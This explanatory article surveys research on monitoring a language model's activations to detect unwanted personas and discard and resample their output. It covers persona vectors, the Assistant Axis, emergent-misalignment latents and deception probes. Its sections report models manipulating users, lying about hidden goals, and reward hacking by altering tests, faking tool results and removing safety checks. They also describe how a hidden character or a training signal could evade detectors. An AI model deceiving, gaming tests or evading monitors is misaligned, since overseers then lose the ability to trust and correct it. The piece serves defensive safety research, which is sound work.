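# Detecting unwanted characters inside a language model and discarding what they write

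## The idea, and what a simulated character is

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The model learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it can write in the voice of many characters, or personas, including some that lie, threaten or sabotage. Developers train a chat model to keep to one helpful character, which researchers call the Assistant, but this training sometimes fails. Under a proposed safeguard, software would monitor the model's internal computations as it writes, discard any text that an unwanted character appears to be producing, and have the model write again.

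Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chat model how to cancel her contract. The draft reply begins with the notice period and the right form, but halfway through it starts to discourage her. It says that cancelling will hurt her credit rating, which is false, and that people in her position usually come to regret it. A detector monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word, and gives this stretch a high score. The company's system discards the draft before she sees any of it and generates a second one from the same starting point, and this one tells her how to cancel.

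That case is invented, but chatbots have changed character in public. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing took on an alter ego, "Sydney", that declared love for users and threatened blackmail. Later, for a brief period, xAI's Grok sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) mentions both episodes.

The safeguard can work only if the model's activations differ when the manipulative character is writing, and if a second sample can come out differently from the first. Whether both conditions hold depends on how a model generates text.

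### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the network looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector, partly using the vectors at earlier positions, so in the upper layers the vector for "bank" in a sentence about fishing differs from the one in a sentence about loans. These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the activations. One run of the network from bottom to top is a forward pass.

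At the top, the network turns the vector at the last position into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

The operator chooses T, the temperature. If there were only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

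Resampling depends on this randomness. If the program draws "unfortunately" instead of "yes", that word becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so two drafts from the same prompt can end up very different. At a temperature near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, so a second draft would repeat the first almost word for word.

Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can copy out its activations. Within the network, information moves only up through the layers or forward to later tokens. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom only when the model outputs a token and takes it back as input. Whatever makes the next sentence manipulative must therefore pass through the activations. Finding it there is harder because the numbers are unlabeled, though Anthropic has identified persona vectors, which are directions in the activations along which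 a trait such as malice grows stronger or weaker.

### Characters in a text predictor

In pre-training, the first stage of training, an optimisation procedure goes through many documents and adjusts a language model's parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. People with aims and beliefs wrote most of those documents, and predicting what they wrote requires modelling those people to some extent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

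Several writers arrived at the idea that this amounts to simulating people. The best-known early statement is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author Janus, published shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its central idea is that the simulator is distinct from the things it simulates. The characters in a text may scheme and plan, but the model that produces them isn't trying to make their plans succeed. It will continue a story to the hero's death if such stories tend to end that way.

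Janus was describing models that had only been pre-trained, which make poor assistants. Given a question, such a model may answer it, add five more questions to make a list, or write a sneering reply like one on a web forum. To make a chatbot, developers put the user's words into a script with two parts, a user and an Assistant, and have the model write the Assistant's lines. They then adjust the model's parameters further, in post-training, so that those lines are helpful and accurate.

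According to Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, post-training doesn't change this basic picture. Pre-training gives the model a large cast of characters, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and a person talking to a chatbot is mostly talking to that character. They call this the persona selection model and don't claim the idea is original. It makes the testable prediction that training on an answer to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

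The prediction fits an otherwise puzzling result. When researchers fine-tune a model to slip security holes into code, it also begins to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone who quietly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious in general. If the researchers reword the prompts so that the user openly asks for insecure code, the same training no longer has this broad effect, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

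Further evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers wrote the start of an admission about a "secret goal" into Claude Opus 4's reasoning and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that it wanted to make paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. Nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the most likely source is the fictional AIs in the pre-training text.

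This is decent evidence that characters from human writing survive into chat models, but weaker evidence that they account for everything a chat model does. Marks and colleagues themselves point out that the internal representations a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, which would bias researchers toward finding what the theory predicts.

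### Whether there is anything besides the character

The same authors leave open whether something other than the persona has aims of its own. On one view, the model as a whole is a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask for inscrutable reasons and could in principle take it off. On the opposite view, the model is more like an operating system that the Assistant runs on, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. Other views fall in between. Post-training might produce a simple routing mechanism that picks which persona speaks next, and its choices could serve an end that no persona has, such as keeping the user engaged. Or the model might be writing a story in which a sincerely helpful Assistant goes bad in a later chapter, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. In that case, examining the Assistant's intentions in the first chapter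 would not reveal the change, because the Assistant has not planned it.

These views matter for a detector because they differ on what there is to detect. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it might learn to switch, on this one topic, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is sincere. The user gets the same false impression either way, but a detector that looks for a lying character would find none in Bob's case.

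Experiments have not settled the matter. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem as though it were text in a programmer's data file. A plain text predictor would behave the same way, so this counts against a strong version of the shoggoth. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a *user's* message about a coin flip, where heads meant an easy probability puzzle and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. It chose "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, it still favoured the outcome the Assistant would like, while the pre-trained model from which Anthropic built it typically stayed near 50%. Traits of the Assistant may be leaking into everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own, and the result is consistent with either explanation.

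Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect that the persona accounts for most of a model's behavior for now, chiefly that training tends to reuse existing machinery. They also expect part of their case to weaken as developers scale up post-training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, which objects to relying on personas in plans for artificial superintelligence (ASI), calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves even today.

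The Anthropic researchers are fairly hopeful about detection. If a deceitful Assistant draws on the same representations as the deceitful humans in the training text, developers have plenty of examples for building probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input and return a score. The safeguard depends on that condition. It can still work if there is some agency outside the persona, provided the harmful behaviour leaves a recognisable trace.

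### Why a character can change halfway

The character can change during a conversation, because the model's only evidence about who is speaking is the text so far, and every new token changes that evidence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that chat models can "drift" from the Assistant into unwanted behaviour.

The Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's Mario games, is the claim, dating from early 2023, that getting a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to call up. One argument for it is that fiction is full of traitors and evil twins, so experienced readers grow suspicious when a narrator insists that somebody is honest. Another is that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of text, but reversing them takes very little more. A hostile character can also be polite when it suits him, so no amount of politeness rules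 him out, whereas a single threat rules out a character who is always polite. If this is right, the model should sooner or later fall into the bad character and stay there.

Critics replied that the argument ignores what a good predictor does with good behaviour. Take a toy case in which Luigi always writes the letter A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and the model begins with 50% on each. Every A is twice as likely to come from Luigi, so after *n* of them

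P(Waluigi) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

After ten As, the probability that the character is Waluigi is about 0.1%, and the chance that the next letter is a B is half that, about 0.05%. Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the probability the model gave Waluigi at the start. Good behaviour makes the good character steadily more credible, so the collapse into Waluigi is not inevitable.

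Defenders of the effect answered that a model sees only a limited stretch of past text. If it sees the last *k* letters, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 / (1 + 2ᵏ), and a small constant risk at every step eventually adds up to near certainty. That is correct, but current models see so much past text that this would take a very large number of steps, at least in the toy case. A Waluigi who hides is a bigger problem for the critics. If he writes exactly what Luigi would write until a trigger appears, each A is equally likely from either of them, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, and the probability stays at 50% however long the good behaviour lasts. The text can't distinguish the two before the trigger, though the model's activations might.

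None of this measures how often the effect occurs. In 2023, the support for it consisted of theory and a collection of conversations in which Bing turned rude and stayed rude, and at least one sceptic suspected cherry-picking. Another expected most of the problem to disappear once models had been trained on enough conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful to the end. These objections leave intact only the modest claim that a change of character is possible and that its timing depends partly on chance.

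### Where the proposal comes from

The parts of the safeguard appear in posts by Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, from November 2023, describes an early, related method that works on text rather than activations. It builds on a published training method in which developers label good and bad passages in the pre-training data, and proposes a separate tag for deceit. The model learns to write the tag whenever deceit is coming, and in use the software blocks the tag by setting its probability to zero. The tag's probability before it is set to zero serves as a "warning light" at every token. Dearnaley suggested that an operator might flag or end a conversation in which a customer-service bot came close to writing an "angry" tag, and that a program exploring several continuations at once could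 use the tags to discard the bad ones.

In December 2023 he proposed looking for deceit inside the network. Deceit is complicated, he argued, because a liar has to invent something plausible and then keep the story consistent. A model has already learned how to do this from people, so if post-training accidentally produces a deceitful Assistant, it is far more likely to reuse that machinery than to build its own. He suggested that researchers take a model fresh from pre-training, give it some prompts that people would tend to follow with lies and others they would follow with the truth, and note which parts of the network are active only for the lies. They would then monitor those parts throughout post-training, making allowance for users who ask for a deceitful character or want to discuss lying.

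If the activity rose, Dearnaley proposed throwing away the whole training run and starting post-training again. He warned against editing the model in response to the signal, because that could teach it to deceive in ways the instruments would not detect. His proposal was to monitor a model during training, and it did not include discarding single outputs.

In January 2024, Dearnaley described rerunning the text itself while explaining the Waluigi effect. He compared Luigi's turn into Waluigi to radioactive decay, except that the odds depend on the plot and rise when Luigi has just acquired a loaded gun or a bag of gold. Rewinding the text to just before the turn and generating it again may produce different random draws that leave Luigi unchanged. Dearnaley used this to illustrate how chance shapes a character. Using it as a safety measure would require a way to tell when to rewind.

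He came closest to combining the two in March 2026, in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* He suggests that if we could detect that the persona had "gone off the rails", we could adjust or replace it, though he concedes that detection might be hard against a clever adversary. He also sketches a trusted auditor persona that inspects the conversation on a side branch. If the auditor reports nothing bad, the system backs up and the main persona continues, leaving no evidence of the inspection in the text.

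The same post also describes a simpler method, which is to sample only from the top 95% of the distribution, as is already common practice. A hidden turn must begin at some first token, and this method will never pick that token if it always lies in the least likely 5%. This helps with abrupt turns, but a turn can also open with an ordinary word, and Dearnaley acknowledges that a run of mildly unlikely choices can leave a model with few good ways to continue. None of these posts proposes the further step of scoring each output by its activations and drawing a new one whenever the score is too high.

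### The five steps, and how to score a detector

While the model is answering a user, the safeguard would run like this:

1. Read: software copies the activations from one or more layers as the model writes.
2. Score: a detector, for instance a probe, turns them into a number that should be high when an unwanted persona is active. An unwanted persona is one that the user did not ask for and that deceives, is hostile or works against the people it serves.
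3. Compare: the system checks the number against a threshold that the operator has set beforehand.
4. Discard: if the number is over the threshold, the system deletes the draft, or the part of it in which the trouble began, before the user sees it.
5. Resample: the model writes again from the last point that the system kept, with new random draws, and the new text goes through the same checks.

A detector can miss a bad output or flag a good one, and the standard measures count these errors separately. Recall, *r*, is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad.

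Suppose the phone company's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are manipulative. The detector flags 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 honest ones. Recall is 9/10, or 90%. The false positive rate is 99/990, or 10%. Precision is 9/108, or about 8%, mostly because manipulative drafts are rare. The 99 false alarms make some customers wait briefly while the model writes another answer, and one customer receives the manipulative draft that the detector missed.

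## How a character shows in the activations

To find a signal for the detector, researchers usually compare a model's activations in two conditions, such as in character and out of character, or before and after training that makes the model worse. Any difference between the two is a candidate signal.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors come from the simplest comparison. A researcher names and describes a trait, such as "evil", and Anthropic's software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and gives a sample pair of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. The pair is "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline".

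The model answers questions under both prompts. It may refuse to be evil, or manage it only half-heartedly, so a second model grades how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, spell out this score, which they take from the persona-vector work. The judge model gives each whole number *s* a probability P(*s*) of being the grade, and the score is the weighted average:

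score = Σ *s* · P(*s*) / Σ P(*s*)

If the judge puts 60% on the number 80, 20% on 90 and the rest on words that aren't numbers, the score is (48 + 18) / 0.8 = 82.5. When less than 25% of the probability falls on numbers, Su and colleagues leave the answer out.

The software then averages the activations over the tokens of the answers, once for answers that show the trait and once for answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

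**v** = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

This gives one vector for each layer. The subtraction works because the two sets of answers are alike in most ways. For example, both are in English and reply to a question, and the parts of the activations that reflect these similarities cancel out. Any other difference between the sets stays in the vector. If the evil answers are also more theatrical, the vector partly represents theatricality, and a high score may reflect only a dramatic style.

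Anthropic studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test whether the vectors could give advance warning of a trait, the researchers wrote system prompts ranging from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, combined them with various user questions, and measured the activations before the answer began. Each trait's vector was more active on prompts that then produced answers showing that trait.

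That test is easier than the safeguard's job. Its system prompts openly called for different degrees of evil, so a vector that registered only the instruction would pass. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It used five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait, and the persona scores rose roughly linearly with the level. This helps forecast what an instruction will do. But the phone company's model has a single system prompt, which doesn't call for manipulation, and the detector has to find the few bad drafts among the many good ones written under that prompt.

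A reading taken before the answer can't distinguish one draft from another, because the activations at the prompt's tokens depend only on the prompt and are the same for every draft. If one draft in a hundred turns manipulative, the early reading may indicate that risk, but it can't identify which draft is manipulative. To judge a particular draft, the system has to read the activations at that draft's tokens.

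### Scoring each token

Herrmann and colleagues do this by taking a score at every token the model writes. If **v** is the persona vector and **a** is the activation at the current token, the score is the projection

*s* = (**v** · **a**) / |**v**|

The dot product **v** · **a** multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds up the results, and |**v**| is the length of **v**. The score therefore measures how far the activation extends in the direction of the persona vector.

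Suppose that a vector for manipulation has only two components, **v** = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The phone company's model writes "you'll regret this", which for simplicity is three tokens:

| Token | Activation **a** | **v** · **a** | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| you'll | (2, 1) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 |
| regret | (1, 3) | 3 + 12 = 15 | 3 |
| this | (4, 7) | 12 + 28 = 40 | 8 |

The average is 4.3 and the peak is 8. The system's choice between them matters a lot when the bad stretch is short. If one token in a 200-token reply scores 8 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.03, while the peak is still 8.

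An activation of (8, −6) would be longer than any in the table, but its score would be (24 − 24) / 5 = 0. The projection ignores any part of an activation at right angles to **v**, which is nearly all of it in a real model with thousands of components. A score of 8 is also hard to interpret until someone has measured the usual scores at that layer.

Herrmann and colleagues tried the method on eight personas that stand for stages of problem-solving, in four open models answering multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over many answers, the scores look sensible, with the "interpreter", who works out what the question means, scoring highest at the start and the "arbiter", who commits to an answer, scoring highest at the end. The results were worse for single paragraphs. A separate model labelled each paragraph with the persona it fitted best, and the researchers checked how high that persona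 ranked in the activation scores. In two of the four models, a fixed ranking of the personas by how common each label was did better than the activation scores.

The scores also helped to predict whether the model's final answer was right, but scores along eight random directions predicted it about as well. So a persona score can be informative for reasons that have little to do with the trait it is named after. Telling a planner from a verifier may be harder than the safeguard's task, since both are serious versions of the same reasoner, and a liar could differ more from the Assistant than they do from each other. But anyone who builds a detector from persona vectors should still compare it with random directions.

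### The Assistant Axis

Someone has to name a trait before building a persona vector for it. *The Assistant Axis* instead measures how far a model is from its normal character, whatever character it has taken on.

The researchers worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then rated each answer as fully, partly or not at all in role. For each role with at least ten answers fully in role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations for those answers to get a vector. They did the same for answers partly in role. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

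Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these points differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

The leading direction is much the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The researchers then added the ordinary Assistant, using answers that the model gave without a role. It fell 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, whereas on the other leading directions it fell in the interior. Inside these models, characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

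The researchers define the axis itself by another subtraction, at each layer:

**Assistant Axis** = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

The direction found by subtraction is roughly the same as the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). The paper recommends the subtraction for other models because the leading component may not have this meaning in them.

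The axis probably existed in some form before post-training, since the pre-trained version of Gemma has nearly the same leading directions. When the researchers pushed pre-trained models toward the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to", the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. This fits the view that developers build the Assistant from helpful people in the training text.

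### Which conversations move a model

To study drift, the researchers had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The three models being studied stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever of the three AI models played the user.

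The model tended to score low on the axis when users pressed it to reflect on itself or describe its experience, confided something painful, or wanted fiction in a particular voice. It stayed near the Assistant end when they asked for a checklist or a technical explanation. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The model's position therefore depends more on the latest message than on earlier drift. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker in inside information and gave unethical advice, then returned to the Assistant's range after several ordinary how-to questions. It refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

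A model that has drifted can come back, which helps the safeguard. But a second draft replies to the same message as the first, so whatever made the first one drift is still there.

Some of the drifted answers were dangerous. One simulated user believed that he was uncovering a mind inside Qwen, and his family was worried. Qwen told him that he was "touching the edges of something real". Llama encouraged another simulated user who spoke of leaving the world behind. These examples were selected, so the researchers also measured how distance from the Assistant relates to harm. They used the roles to put a model at many points along the axis in a first turn, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The correlation between its distance from the Assistant and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models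 near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But distance is not the same as harm, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

So a low score is better evidence of a change than of a problem. These results all come from models that are much less capable than the current best and that either weren't trained in step-by-step reasoning or had it switched off.

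### Comparing a model before and after bad training

Researchers can also compare two versions of one model. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault makes a model malicious in general, so researchers have a good version and a bad version that are otherwise almost the same.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code, then asking the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The normal GPT-4o suggests freelance work first, while the version trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a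 bank and then running a Ponzi scheme.

To see what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector out of a few parts. These parts are the latents, and each has its own direction in activation space. Their autoencoder had about 2.1 million latents and could use only 64 of them for any one token, a restriction that tends to give each latent a recognisable meaning. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o before post-training, and then searched as follows:

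1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions, average each latent's activation over all tokens, and subtract the first average from the second.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the activations of the original model, which researchers call steering, and have a grader count the misaligned answers. Keep the ten latents that cause the most, at strengths that leave no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
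4. Look at the texts on which those ten are most active.

The strongest of them was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German pilot in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowd. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. When they added its direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model answered like a comic-book villain. Offered one wish by a user, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Most of the next few latents related to sarcasm.

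Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more crimes without making it get more facts wrong, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did increase factual errors. Su and colleagues found that fine-tuning two smaller open models on OpenAI's wrong advice produced almost no general misalignment, but fine-tuning them on answers in an openly evil voice produced a lot. That supports the idea that training spreads a character more readily than it spreads errors.

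The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from the others. The latent also gave early warning when they mixed good and bad training examples. It rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

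Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade by cheating. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that passes its tests dishonestly, for instance by altering them. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so that test alone would not have revealed a problem. Yet the toxic persona latent was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest code, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. In narrower tests, the model did misbehave more often, claiming results from tools it couldn't use and removing safety checks that stood in the way of its task.

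This is good evidence that activations can reveal a fault that a standard test misses. But it concerns whole models, with scores averaged over many tokens and questions. The safeguard has to separate a bad answer from a good one by the same model, and a latent that works well for whole models could do this badly.

### The Assistant's own latents

Bad training also weakens some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the latents whose activations fell the most. Many of them relate to answering questions or giving advice.

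The latent whose activation fell the most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In web text, it is active on instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. When the researchers steered the misaligned models to restore this activation, misaligned and incoherent answers each dropped below 1% in every model.

Many of the helpful latents that could repair a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when the researchers reduced them. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it, and suggests that taking on a new persona generally means suppressing the default one. If so, a detector could measure both the presence of a bad character and the absence of the Assistant. Nobody has yet shown that using both measurements catches more bad answers than using either alone.

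### From correlation to cause

A latent may rise with bad behaviour without having any part in producing it. Steering is the usual way to check. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token,

**a**′ = **a** + α**v**

and sees whether the behaviour changes. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Persona vectors pass this check, since steering with the evil vector made Anthropic's models talk about unethical acts. The Assistant Axis passes it as well. Pushed away from the Assistant, Qwen no longer gave its own name when playing a debugger, and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Pushed toward the Assistant, the models gave far fewer harmful answers to prompts that tried to talk them into a villainous role.

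*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated OpenAI's search in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each badly trained model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. From the latents that had shifted most, the researchers picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of these made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from the bad training itself.

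They also steered with random latents from the same most-shifted group, to rule out that any push would do this. In the three models for which they give averages, the random latents reached a misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, while the chosen ones averaged 2% to 5%. So the meaning of a latent matters, but the size of its shift did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address this problem with a different ranking. They take one misaligned model and collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer they estimate how much each latent contributed to it:

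δ = −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

Here **d** is the latent's direction, **a** is the activation at a token of the prompt, and **ā** is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient **g** is the rate at which the loss, a measure of how unlikely the answer is, rises as the activation changes. The first factor measures how much more likely the latent could make the answer, and the second measures how far the latent is above its average. If one more unit of the latent would lower the loss by 0.2, and the latent is 3 units above its average, then δ is 0.6. For a latent that has no influence on the answer, δ is zero, even if the latent is 10 units above its average.

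Dupre la Tour and Mossing run the calculation on a bad answer and an acceptable one, then subtract the acceptable answer's result from the bad one's. The 100 latents that ranked highest by this difference included more that could steer a model into or out of misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most. The calculation needs the finished answer and a backward pass through the network, so it is better suited to choosing what a detector should monitor than to monitoring itself.

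A latent can be used to detect manipulation without causing it, as long as the two keep occurring together. They may stop doing so in situations the researchers didn't test, but this is less likely if the manipulation depends on the latent.

Adding a direction to a model's activations doesn't establish that the behaviour depends on it, because it shows only one way to produce the behaviour. Removing the direction is more informative, but the results vary. OpenAI reported that subtracting the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment in the GPT-4o trained on insecure code but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. Vetter and colleagues found that removing the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from badly trained versions of the same models. Those versions presumably misbehave through some other mechanism,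 which a detector that reads only the strongest latent might miss.

Steering is also imprecise. When GPT-4o was steered strongly enough to produce misalignment, its answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off. Herrmann and colleagues used their reasoning personas to steer four models toward better exam answers. Three improved by one to four percentage points, but the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 53% correct to 38.5%.

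### What a direction can't cover

A persona vector or latent belongs to one layer of one model. Another model's activations may have a different number of components, and even models with similar maps of characters can differ in the details. In Qwen and Llama, the third direction of the persona space runs roughly from intuitive to analytical roles, while in Gemma it seems to separate solitary roles from sociable ones. Within a model, Vetter and colleagues found latents that could induce misalignment only in the middle layers. The latents that changed in early layers mostly reflected the structure of the prompt, and those that changed in late layers mostly reflected the structure of the output.

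An operator who updates the model has to test the detector again, but may not have to rebuild it. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o before post-training, and it still gave useful readings after the model had been post-trained and briefly fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training may require other tools.

Traits also overlap. Herrmann and colleagues measured how many independent directions their eight persona vectors really covered, using the effective rank:

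effective rank = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

Each σᵢ² measures the variation along one independent direction. The result ranges from 1, when one direction accounts for all the variation, to 8, when all eight contribute equally. The four models scored between 1.85 and 3.74, so the eight names corresponded to about two to four distinguishable personas. Part of the overlap may come from using the same prompt template for every persona.

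One latent can also be linked to more than one fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied one model that was broadly misaligned and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first for both faults. They call it "provocative", and it is most active on heated political argument. A detector that uses it might catch both faults, but it could also flag an angry speech that a user asked for.

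The hardest character to detect is one nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. They also tried the first stage of the search without those questions, using only the training data, and the toxic persona still ranked 58th out of 2.1 million latents. Someone reading the top hundred could have noticed it, but confirming which latents cause harm still required a test for that harm.

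Even a well-chosen latent accounts for only some unwanted behavior. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent did not make it more likely to pretend that it had used a tool, but steering with a different latent, most active on conversations in which one character lies to another, did. The toxic persona latent might therefore not activate on a character that lies politely, which is one reason researchers build separate probes for deception.

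A model can also give bad answers with no clear sign of a malicious character. GPT-4o gave a mixture of incoherent and mildly malicious replies after fine-tuning on human-written data, some of it harmless. One version, trained on ordinary Python code, suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to "assert dominance" over a neighbour. The toxic persona latent was not very active in models trained on such data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* disputes that emergent misalignment is the same as playing a toxic character. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers that clustered near the top of a rating scale, unlike normal models role-playing toxic personas. If the paper is right, a detector built from role-play examples may have learned to recognise something other than emergent misalignment.

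The Assistant Axis depends less on guessing which unwanted character will appear, because any large departure from the Assistant lowers the score. However, it would flag an angel as well as a demon, and it could miss a false warning about a customer's credit rating if the model wrote it in the Assistant's usual helpful tone.

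## Detecting a character that hides its aims

Software that reads only a model's text can catch a character that insults or threatens people, but a liar's text may look the same as an honest answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked two fine-tuned versions of one open model whether they had a certain hidden goal. Only one did, but both denied it, and nothing in the text separated the lie from the honest answer. A classifier that read the models' activations flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

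That was in October 2026. Earlier classifiers of this kind detected some lies almost perfectly but did worse than chance on others, and researchers only partly understand why.

### Training a linear probe

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which learns from examples that someone has labelled honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a recipe that several studies have reused since 2025:

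1. Take about 200 simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Insert each fact as the model's reply under two different system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Run the model on both versions and copy the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from the activation at a token, which of the two prompts the model had seen.

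The words of the reply are the same in both versions, so the probe has to rely on traces that the prompt left in the activations. Dropping the last few tokens keeps the probe from simply learning to recognise true statements, because a sentence cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false.

Logistic regression turns an activation into a probability:

P = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

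Here **a** is the activation at one token, **w** is a list of weights, one for each component of **a**, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the **w** and b that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [*y* log P + (1 − *y*) log(1 − P)] + λ|**w**|²

The label *y* is 1 for tokens that follow the deceptive prompt and 0 for the others. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Giving a deceptive token a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, while giving it 0.9 adds only 0.1. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could easily fit coincidental patterns in the facts it learns from, because it has thousands of weights and only about 200 facts.

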